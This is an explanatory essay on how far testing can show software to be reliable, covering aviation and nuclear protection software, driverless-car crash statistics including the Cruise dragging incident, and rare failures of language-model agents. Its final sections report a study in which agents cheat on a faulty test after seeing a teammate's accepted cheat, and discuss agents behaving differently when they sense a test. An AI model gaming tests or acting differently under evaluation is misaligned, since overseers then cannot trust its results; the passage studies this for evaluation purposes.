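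The assumption of a tenth of a second per test now looks pessimistic for small programs. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) ran an in-service control algorithm about a million times a second on one processor core. That speed cuts the time in the top row to about 11 years, or four days on a thousand cores. When Ashmore also checked every result against a formal specification, the speed dropped to 320 tests a second. The top row would then take about 36,000 years on one core, or under four years on ten thousand cores, which is expensive but possible.

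Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least for small programs. Looking back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast simulation shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the oracle. The simulator has to reproduce everything the program will meet in flight, at the right frequency, including events that occur once in hundreds of millions of hours. A program that fails under a rare combination of bad weather and broken sensors can pass any number of simulated hours if nobody thought to simulate that combination.

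Developers can easily overlook something their software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a program whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS and assured the assessors of this. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

### Several versions of the same program

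Engineers guard against broken hardware by installing spare parts, and N-version programming applies this idea to bugs. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer.

Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail on the same input with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Three million tests are enough to show that one version fails on fewer than one input in a million, so using three versions seems to avoid billions of hours of testing. But Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions tend to fail together, the rate could be anything up to about 10⁻² per hour.

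Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another version that had already been through several million tests.

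Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, each at the average rate of about 0.0007, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion.

One reason is that people make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly alike. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents (2026)* reports that later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few categories of fault.

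Littlewood gives another reason, which applies even if the programmers have nothing in common: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 10% × 10% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent, when they would fail together on one input in a million.

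Professional aircraft programmers might write better versions than the students did, with more independent failures, but nobody can check this at the reliability that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An assessor who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is 10⁻⁷.

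Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, but those versions still tend to fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined solutions to 224 problems from twelve models. The solutions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, although mixing different models helped somewhat.

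Multiple versions can still be worth having. Littlewood notes that the experiments found some improvement over a single version, though nobody can say how much to expect in a particular case. Multiple versions are especially useful when the system can do something safe if they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to continue and land safely.

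### Targets that testing can reach

Most safety systems don't have to be as reliable as flight controls. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers measure its reliability by its probability of failure per demand. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the original requirement for the main protection software was one failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues report that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review of the whole plant showed that this was enough, partly because the station also had a separate backup system. After the licence was granted, extensive tests on realistic demands supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence. The rule of three, in its 99% form, requires only about 4,600 demands for that.

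Ashmore's test system could run far more tests. Claiming with 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in a million demands takes 4.6 million tests, which one core can run in about four hours, even with every result checked. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has only 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and 32 cores can try them all in less than a day. Ashmore also suggests testing a monitoring program on every input that requires it to act, and no others, if there are few enough. Someone would still have to consider what happens if the program acts when it shouldn't.

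Even rough numbers of this kind are useful because engineers often assess a whole system by combining the failure rates of its parts. Some enter an implausibly low rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹. The software then appears never to be the problem, and they may spend their effort on the wrong component.

How low a failure rate testing can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit, though people sometimes cite them for one, usually about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

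### A hundred million hours in the logs

The rule of three is so simple that people use it where it doesn't apply. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common case. A company wants to run safety-critical software on an existing operating system, and it has logs of about 100 million hours in which the relevant function never failed. The safety standard permits one failure in ten million hours. By the rule of three, 30 million failure-free hours would be enough for 95% confidence, so the company seems to have more than three times what it needs.

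The calculation works only if the new inputs have the same distribution as those in the logs and somebody noticed and recorded every failure. The software must also start each run from the same state, or behave as if it did. An operating system will rarely meet these conditions. It receives a huge sequence of inputs between start-up and shut-down, and it has probably never received the same sequence twice. Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how anyone would show that future inputs will match past ones.

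They insist that the two distributions be identical, not just similar. Some programs have a maintenance mode, switched on by a special combination of inputs, in which they stop doing their normal job. If nobody used that combination in the logged hours but the new application occasionally sends it, the program will fail repeatedly, even though almost every input is the same as before.

Taken literally, this condition would rule out nearly all evidence from past use. That seems too strict, since most small differences between two groups of users must be harmless. But an assessor who treats the program as a black box can't tell which differences are harmless, and a very rare input that triggers a failure can be enough to make a claim of one failure in ten million hours false.

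Protection systems come much closer to meeting the conditions. Many of them handle one short demand and then return to their starting state, so each demand is a separate trial. A program that keeps some memory can also qualify if it resets regularly and the tester counts everything between two resets as a single input. The Therac-25's counter would therefore have invalidated any estimate that treated each "set" command as a separate trial.

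### Adding evidence about the design

Besides knowing the software's test results, the assessors at Sizewell B had examined how its makers developed it and had analysed its code. At one stage, they seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident it would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, they could safely treat a rate of no more than one in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues asked whether such reasoning is ever sound. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a single belief stated by the assessor and finds the worst case consistent with it.

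Suppose an assessor has studied a system's design and is 99% confident that its probability of failure per demand is at most 0.0005. Before any tests, the worst case is that the 99% sits exactly at 0.0005 and the other 1% stands for a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105.

This is about 20 times the assessor's original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt.

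Now suppose the system handles 50 realistic demands without failing. It clearly doesn't always fail, so the worst case changes. The most damaging place for the 1% is now a failure probability of about 0.02. A much worse system would probably have failed during the tests, and a better one would do less harm. A system that fails on 2% of demands gets through 50 of them with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. For one that fails on 0.05%, the probability is about 0.975. Updating the beliefs gives

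(0.99 × 0.975 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.36 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.975 + 0.01 × 0.36) ≈ 0.00057.

The assessor can now use a figure only slightly worse than 0.0005. By themselves, 50 demands without a failure would show only that the probability of failure per demand is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. The result therefore depends mostly on the design evidence, and it is only as good as the assessor's estimate of 99%. Experts are not known to be reliable at judging such probabilities, partly because they seldom learn how reliable the systems they assessed turned out to be.

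More tests bring the figure closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the assessor has not ruled out that the true value is exactly 0.0005. To go lower, the assessor must also put some probability on the program having no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo show that if this probability is 50%, a year of use without failures gives at least an 80% chance of another such year at the same level of use, whatever the program's failure rate would be if it had faults. With no prior knowledge, that chance was only 50%.

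For aircraft, they suggest that 90% confidence in the absence of catastrophic faults could by itself satisfy the regulators' wording, since a fault-free program never fails. But nobody would accept the program if the remaining 10% chance of a fault might mean a failure on one flight in a hundred. The makers would also have to show by testing that any remaining faults rarely cause failures, though this would not take billions of hours. In practice, regulators certify airliners without this calculation and rely on evidence about how engineers developed and checked the software.

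A 90% chance of having no faults is plausible only for small programs. The best result Ladkin quotes is one defect per 25,000 lines of code, from a smart-card project. If defects occur independently at that rate, a program of 2,500 lines has about a 90% chance of having none, but one of 100,000 lines has less than a 2% chance. The chance of having no dangerous defects is somewhat higher, since not every defect is dangerous.

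This favours designs like Sizewell B's, in which about 100,000 lines of software have a much simpler hard-wired backup. Littlewood considers a main system that fails once in 10,000 demands and a backup with a 1% chance of containing any fault. Even if a faulty backup always failed when the main system did, both would fail on only one demand in a million. This assumes that the main system is no more likely to fail if the backup is faulty, which is more plausible than two complex programs failing independently.

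## What test miles prove: driverless cars

Driverless cars have an easier target than airliners, because human drivers have a lot of fatal crashes. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in 3.7 million hours, whereas aviation regulators want a billion hours between catastrophic failures. Some engineers want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) calls for safety-critical systems to have a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours, and thinks AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. Demonstrating even the human rate takes a great deal of driving.

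### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars must drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

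Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have a 78% chance of failing this test, because it would probably have at least one death in 275 million miles. After a death, its owners would have to compare the fleet's death rate with the human rate, which takes much longer.

Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43, a gap of 11. But the fleet's count varies by chance, typically by about √43, or 6.6. For 95% confidence, the gap must be at least 1.645 times 6.6, which is also about 11, so the fleet has only an even chance of showing that it is safer. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the fleet is only 5% safer.

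Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to draw conclusions about them. The last column uses the pace of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026.

| What testers count | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a 20% lower rate | Time for the latter at Waymo's pace |
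|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion | Over 50 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million | 10 months |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million | 4 months |

Kalra and Paddock treated the death rate for human drivers as fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. If it takes decades of driving to show that a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers, the rate it has to beat may be lower by the end.

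### What Waymo's miles support

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in five American metropolitan areas. It had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*. The company compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

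It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, or about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. The human figure includes an upward adjustment because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders have checked part of it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The researchers also counted crashes without injuries, but companies have to report much smaller bumps than people do. *Rise of the machines* explains that the researchers therefore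 read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's total is now almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths alone. It reports 95% fewer crashes in the combined category, about 3 instead of 58.

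This makes it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, since similar crashes cause serious injuries and deaths. That inference depends on serious crashes being no more likely to be fatal when a computer is driving, and there have been too few serious crashes so far to check.

Direct evidence may not be far off, because Waymo's advantage seems to be much larger than 20%. Suppose its cars cause 80% fewer deaths than RAND's national rate. If they drive 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, Waymo can claim a lower rate than human drivers with 95% confidence, and it would have about an 87% chance of managing this. At its pace in early 2026, it would reach that distance around the start of 2028. (The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so a proper test would need a local rate and a somewhat different distance.)

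### New software and new cities

All these calculations treat the miles as repeated trials of one system, but Waymo's figures combine every version of its software since the service began. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, which counts only the running time since the last change, most of those miles would not count.

A software version that stays in use for a month covers about 17 million miles at Waymo's pace. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, and a version as good as Waymo's average would have about 11, so a month is enough to confirm that it avoids injuries better than human drivers do. But suppose an update introduces a fault that kills someone once every 50 million miles on average. This fault alone would give the cars nearly twice the human death rate, yet a month of driving would have only a 29% chance of revealing it.

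Waymo says it combines data from different software versions because splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and notes that most of the miles are recent. It approves each new version on other evidence, including simulations and a safety case, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. This is reasonable as long as the process stays much the same, but the record then supports a claim about how Waymo develops its software rather than about the version now on the road.

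A new city changes the operational profile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that any comparison depends on geography, driving conditions and the choice of human benchmark as well as on miles. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 2.49 per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, while its own rates are 0.86 and 0.67. San Francisco is far more dangerous than Los Angeles for human drivers but apparently not for Waymo's cars, so human crash rates are a poor guide to how the cars will do in a new city.

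Results from a new city are also unreliable at first. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles, which it reports as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two on average over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance. In the IIHS study, Waymo crashed 4% more often than human drivers in Austin, where it had only just started. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too little on them.

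### A pedestrian under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had just struck, and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024) compiled this timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultants Exponent.

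| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto a crossing ahead. The software predicts that she will leave the lane in time, and the car keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the next lane. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 miles an hour. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer. |
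| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.8 | The car stops, then moves off again about a twentieth of a second later. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet. |

The software had predicted that the paths of the woman and the Nissan would cross, but it did not consider that the two might collide. It lost track of her soon after the collision. If the driverless car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have touched her.

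The car moved the second time because of a safety feature that made it pull over to the side of the road after some collisions, to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The woman was too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect her properly, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. A camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car stopped early only because one of its wheels was slipping. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

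Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so presumably every part worked as its designers intended. The fault was in the design, which let the car drive off without establishing where the pedestrian was.

California's regulators had already allowed Cruise to operate without drivers and to charge for rides. It is less clear what Cruise had tested, because neither investigation covered its safety engineering. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, deals mainly with what the company told officials after the crash. Predicting a pedestrian's path, braking for an obstacle and pulling over after a crash are all routine tasks. Cruise had probably tested each of them, but perhaps not in this order. Some of its staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash.

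If testers list 20 kinds of event that can happen on a street, there are 6,840 possible sequences of three different events. Each sequence may be extremely rare, but together they are not. Koopman similarly points out that if the woman in the Cruise crash had seen the Nissan coming, she might have run back in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car's software would again have needed to detect that she was in danger.

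### Too many dark traffic lights at once

In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars were already designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation before they go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when the service was small. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the workers fell behind.

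The check had worked earlier when a single car reached a dark traffic light. It failed when too many cars were waiting for the same few people, so driving one car past dark lights for any number of miles would not have revealed the problem. A larger fleet makes such a queue more likely, even if the software stays the same.

Crash rates barely reflect this kind of failure either. Waymo includes a stopped car in its comparison only if another vehicle runs into it. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes isn't counted, even if it holds up an ambulance.

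### Simulating the hard cases

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need methods besides test drives, including simulation and tests of particular scenarios. In scenario simulation, testers describe a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and run the driving software through many variations of it on a computer.

This can save a lot of driving. If a scenario occurs f times per mile and the car crashes in a fraction p of those cases, the scenario adds f × p crashes per mile. By the rule of three, 3,000 simulated runs without a crash show with 95% confidence that p is below one in 1,000. If the scenario occurs once in a million miles, it then causes less than one crash in a billion miles. Showing that on the road would take 3 billion miles without such a crash. Testers can also repeat the runs for every new version of the software.

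Waymo used simulation to get early evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

That is encouraging, but the scenarios all came from crashes that people had, so they can't show how often Waymo's software would cause a crash that a human driver would not. Cruise's car did something similar when it drove on after hitting something. Exponent accepted that an alert person would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

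Calculating f × p also requires a good estimate of f and, as with flight-control software, a simulator that matches real conditions. For the Cruise crash, for example, the simulator would have had to reproduce how the car's body hid the woman from its sensors.

Even a simple scenario has too many variations to test. If six quantities describe it, such as the speed of each car and the distance between the cars, and each can take ten values, there are a million combinations. Testers can avoid most of this work by assuming monotonicity, which means that if the software succeeds in a hard version of a scenario, it will succeed in every easier one. They then need to run only the hardest versions. For example, if a car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, they don't test it at 30 metres.

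Driving agents have been found to fail in easier situations than ones they handle safely. Suppose the software brakes hard for anything within 25 metres but tries to steer around anything further away. It may stop safely for a pedestrian 20 metres away but swerve into her path when she is 30 metres away. Each change of tactic can create a boundary like this. In software that has learned to drive from data, nobody wrote the boundaries down, so testers don't know where to look for them and can't safely skip the easy cases.

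## Rare actions and behaviour that changes under test: language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out some of what the model writes, for example by running commands, sending emails or changing files. Like driving software trained on data, it follows rules that nobody wrote down, so testers mostly have to judge it by what it does.

Suppose a company tests such an agent on managing its files, finds nothing wrong and puts it to work. A month later the agent deletes a database that it should have kept. Perhaps it always had a tiny chance of writing that command, and this time the random choice of tokens produced it. Perhaps it received a request or read a file unlike anything in the tests. Or perhaps it behaved well earlier because it picked up signs that it was being tested. Repeating the same tests enough times would expose the first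 problem, but not the other two.

### One run in a billion

By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails less than once in a billion runs takes three billion runs without a failure. Estimating a probability of one in a billion to within about 10% takes even more, around 100 billion ordinary runs (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Failures this rare can still matter, because if a billion people each used the agent once a day, the failure would occur about once a day on average.

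Importance sampling estimates a failure rate from far fewer runs. The tester samples from an altered version of the model in which the failure is common, and gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model writes a destructive command in one run in a million, and the altered version writes it in one run in ten. A hundred runs of the altered version will contain about ten such commands. Each counts as 0.000001 / 0.1, or 0.00001, instead of 1. The estimate is therefore 10 × 0.00001 / 100, which is one in a million.

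In general, let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces the output y, and q(y) the probability that the altered version does. Let F(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. From N outputs of the altered version, the estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of F(y) × p(y)/q(y).

This estimate is right on average, as long as the altered version can produce every failing output that the original can. The altered version produces an output y with probability q(y), and each occurrence is weighted by p(y)/q(y), so on average y contributes p(y), its probability under the original. A language model calculates the probability of each token as it writes, so a tester with full access to both versions can calculate the weights exactly.

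The estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the one-in-a-million failure can happen in two equally likely ways, and the altered version makes one of them common but the other even rarer, at one in a billion. A hundred runs will almost certainly show only the common one, and the estimate will be about half the true value. If the rare one appeared, its weight would be 500 and the estimate would jump to about 5, which is impossible for a probability. Large weights are more likely with long outputs, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original version gives each of 50 tokens a probability 10% higher than the altered version does, those tokens alone multiply the weight by about 117.

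Yang and colleagues train the altered version to balance these two needs. The training signal rewards outputs that come closer to the failure and penalises the altered version for departing from the original's probabilities at each token. Their method strengthens the penalty during training if the weights become too uneven.

They tried it on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were harmless, such as a particular token appearing in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. With events like these, they could check their answers against accurate reference values, even for probabilities as low as one in a billion. At every step of an ordinary run, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, so even a run without the target token helps to measure how likely it was.

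The table shows some results for GPT-2 Small. Each row gives the number of runs needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column also accounts for training the altered version.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary runs | Runs of the altered version | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, anywhere in 50 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | About 950-fold |
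| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three common tokens in any order, within 10 | 1 in 150 | 455 | 256 | None (about 150 times the cost) |

For single tokens in the first row's range of probabilities, the average saving was above 800-fold at all three output lengths and every reported level of accuracy. The savings on three-token events are smaller partly because those events are less rare, so ordinary sampling is at less of a disadvantage. But combinations also seem to be harder for the method. A single rare token in ten-token outputs took about 350 runs of the altered version, compared with 4,096 for three tokens in any order.

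Deleting a database takes a long sequence of tokens rather than a single one, and an agent may write thousands of tokens before it does so. The tester also needs a signal that rises as the failure gets closer. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, even if most delete commands are harmless. But if the signal misses one way of failing, the penalty cannot restore it, and the weights may still look even because the missing outputs never appear. Pratt had a similar worry about engineers who don't test a table cell because they believe no division can reach it.

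### The worst query in a hundred thousand

Yang and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the risk from one fixed prompt. But users send many different prompts, and a few may be far more dangerous than the rest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst prompts will be from a much smaller test.

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 can look safe in any ordinary test. But if a model answers 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

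The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. For each query with elicitation probability p, Jones and colleagues calculate the score

−ln(−ln p),

which increases with p. If the upper end of the distribution has a certain common shape, the highest score to expect among n queries rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

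Suppose, as a made-up example, that in a test of 1,000 queries the riskiest 1% have a p of at least e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%, and the single riskiest has a p of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. The exponent halves between the riskiest one in 100 and the riskiest one in 1,000. If the line continues, it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries in use should then have a p of about e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 29%, although no query in the test had a p above about 0.7%.

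Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of harmful information and tested four of the company's models from 2024 and earlier. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit the harmful information. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off.

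The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. They were more often too high, which is the safer error, but the low forecasts would falsely reassure a developer who relied on them.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a model can calculate that in a single step. Real harmful answers can take many forms, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers to 10,000 queries and searched them for telltale words. They then forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

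The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, which is the operational profile again. This profile is especially hard to estimate when some users are trying to make the model misbehave, because an attacker who learns from each refusal doesn't draw queries at random. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas a popular model may receive billions.

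Testers can also reach rare inputs by splitting one very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. The tester takes a sample of inputs, keeps the 10% that bring the model closest to the failure, and makes varied copies of those. The tester then repeats the selection and copying until some inputs cause the failure. Multiplying the fractions from each round gives an estimate of the failure's probability.

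Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to very small models with one, two or four layers. They varied the numbers the model computes internally from the text rather than the text itself, because searches through text often find no failing input and return an estimate of exactly zero. A drawback is that the method has to assume how those numbers are distributed for real inputs.

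Their method was usually more accurate than an older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The older method did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. Anyone deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer the second kind of scoring, since a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm, which leads to some extra checking.

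### Cheating after a teammate does

In all these methods, the tester knows roughly which inputs to vary. But an agent's history also includes many other things, such as the files it has read and messages from other agents, and there are far too many possible histories to try them all. A tester can easily leave out a part that matters.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a case from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited code tailored to particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the mistake. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test, for instance with code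 that gave the wrong answer for that one input.

Agents on a team could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. The table shows how often agents cheated when they all used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
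| The problem alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| The problem and a sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Someone who tested these agents one at a time would conclude that they seldom cheat. The model and the rule against cheating are the same in every row, and only the history changes. More tests of lone agents would make the 7% figure more precise but would not reveal the 94% figure.

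Part of the effect probably comes from the label, which agents seem to treat as permission. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned that the cheat had been accepted, and they copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it didn't. But agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. When the labels came from an automatic check, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected, which permission can't explain.

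Cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, where the figures were 39% and 32%. A test that starts every problem in a new conversation would miss this effect, just as frequent restarts would have hidden the fault in the Therac-25's counter.

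Other models reacted differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts with an accepted cheat in view, and reported the faulty test every time. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put its cheating rate below about 3.6%, but they probably weren't fully independent, because most of Vaid's experiments ran 14 problems six times each.

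Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in companies that use teams of agents. They do show that a tester can't assume an agent will behave in a team as it did alone.

### When the agent can tell that it is a test

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars switched to cleaner settings during official emissions tests. A language-model agent could also behave differently under test, even if nobody planned it. Test problems often have a standard format, an unusually tidy set of files or an obvious opportunity to misbehave, and the agent's behaviour may depend on any of these.

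Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets out what this means for testers in a theorem. It describes an agent by the probability of each action, given the history h so far and a signal z that is correlated with being tested. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes the agent on only a finite set of histories.
2. The agent's actions can depend on z.
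3. There are two possible agents that act identically on every history in the test, with the signals that appear there, but differently on some history outside it.

No test of this kind can tell the two agents apart. The probability of any record that a test might produce is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the agent's moves. The tester follows the same procedure with both agents, and both respond with the same probabilities, so any given record is as likely with one agent as with the other. Any rule that turns records into verdicts will therefore pass the two agents equally often.

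The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, that the agents behave the same way wherever the tester looks. The proof would hold even without any signal. It is the same argument as for the sealed box with a combination lock, where a longer combination is always possible, and it doesn't show how likely such an agent is.

When a deterministic program passes a test on the input 7, it will give the right answer on 7 from then on. A tester can't assume the same of an agent that correctly refuses a certain request, because the signs of testing are part of the agent's percept history. The agent may receive a different input when a real user types the same words. Trying more requests in the same recognisable setting doesn't solve this problem.

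Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on how much the agent's behaviour can change. Let I be the information that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test, measured in natural units, and suppose that tests and real use are equally common. The probability of any action can then differ between the two by at most

√(2I).

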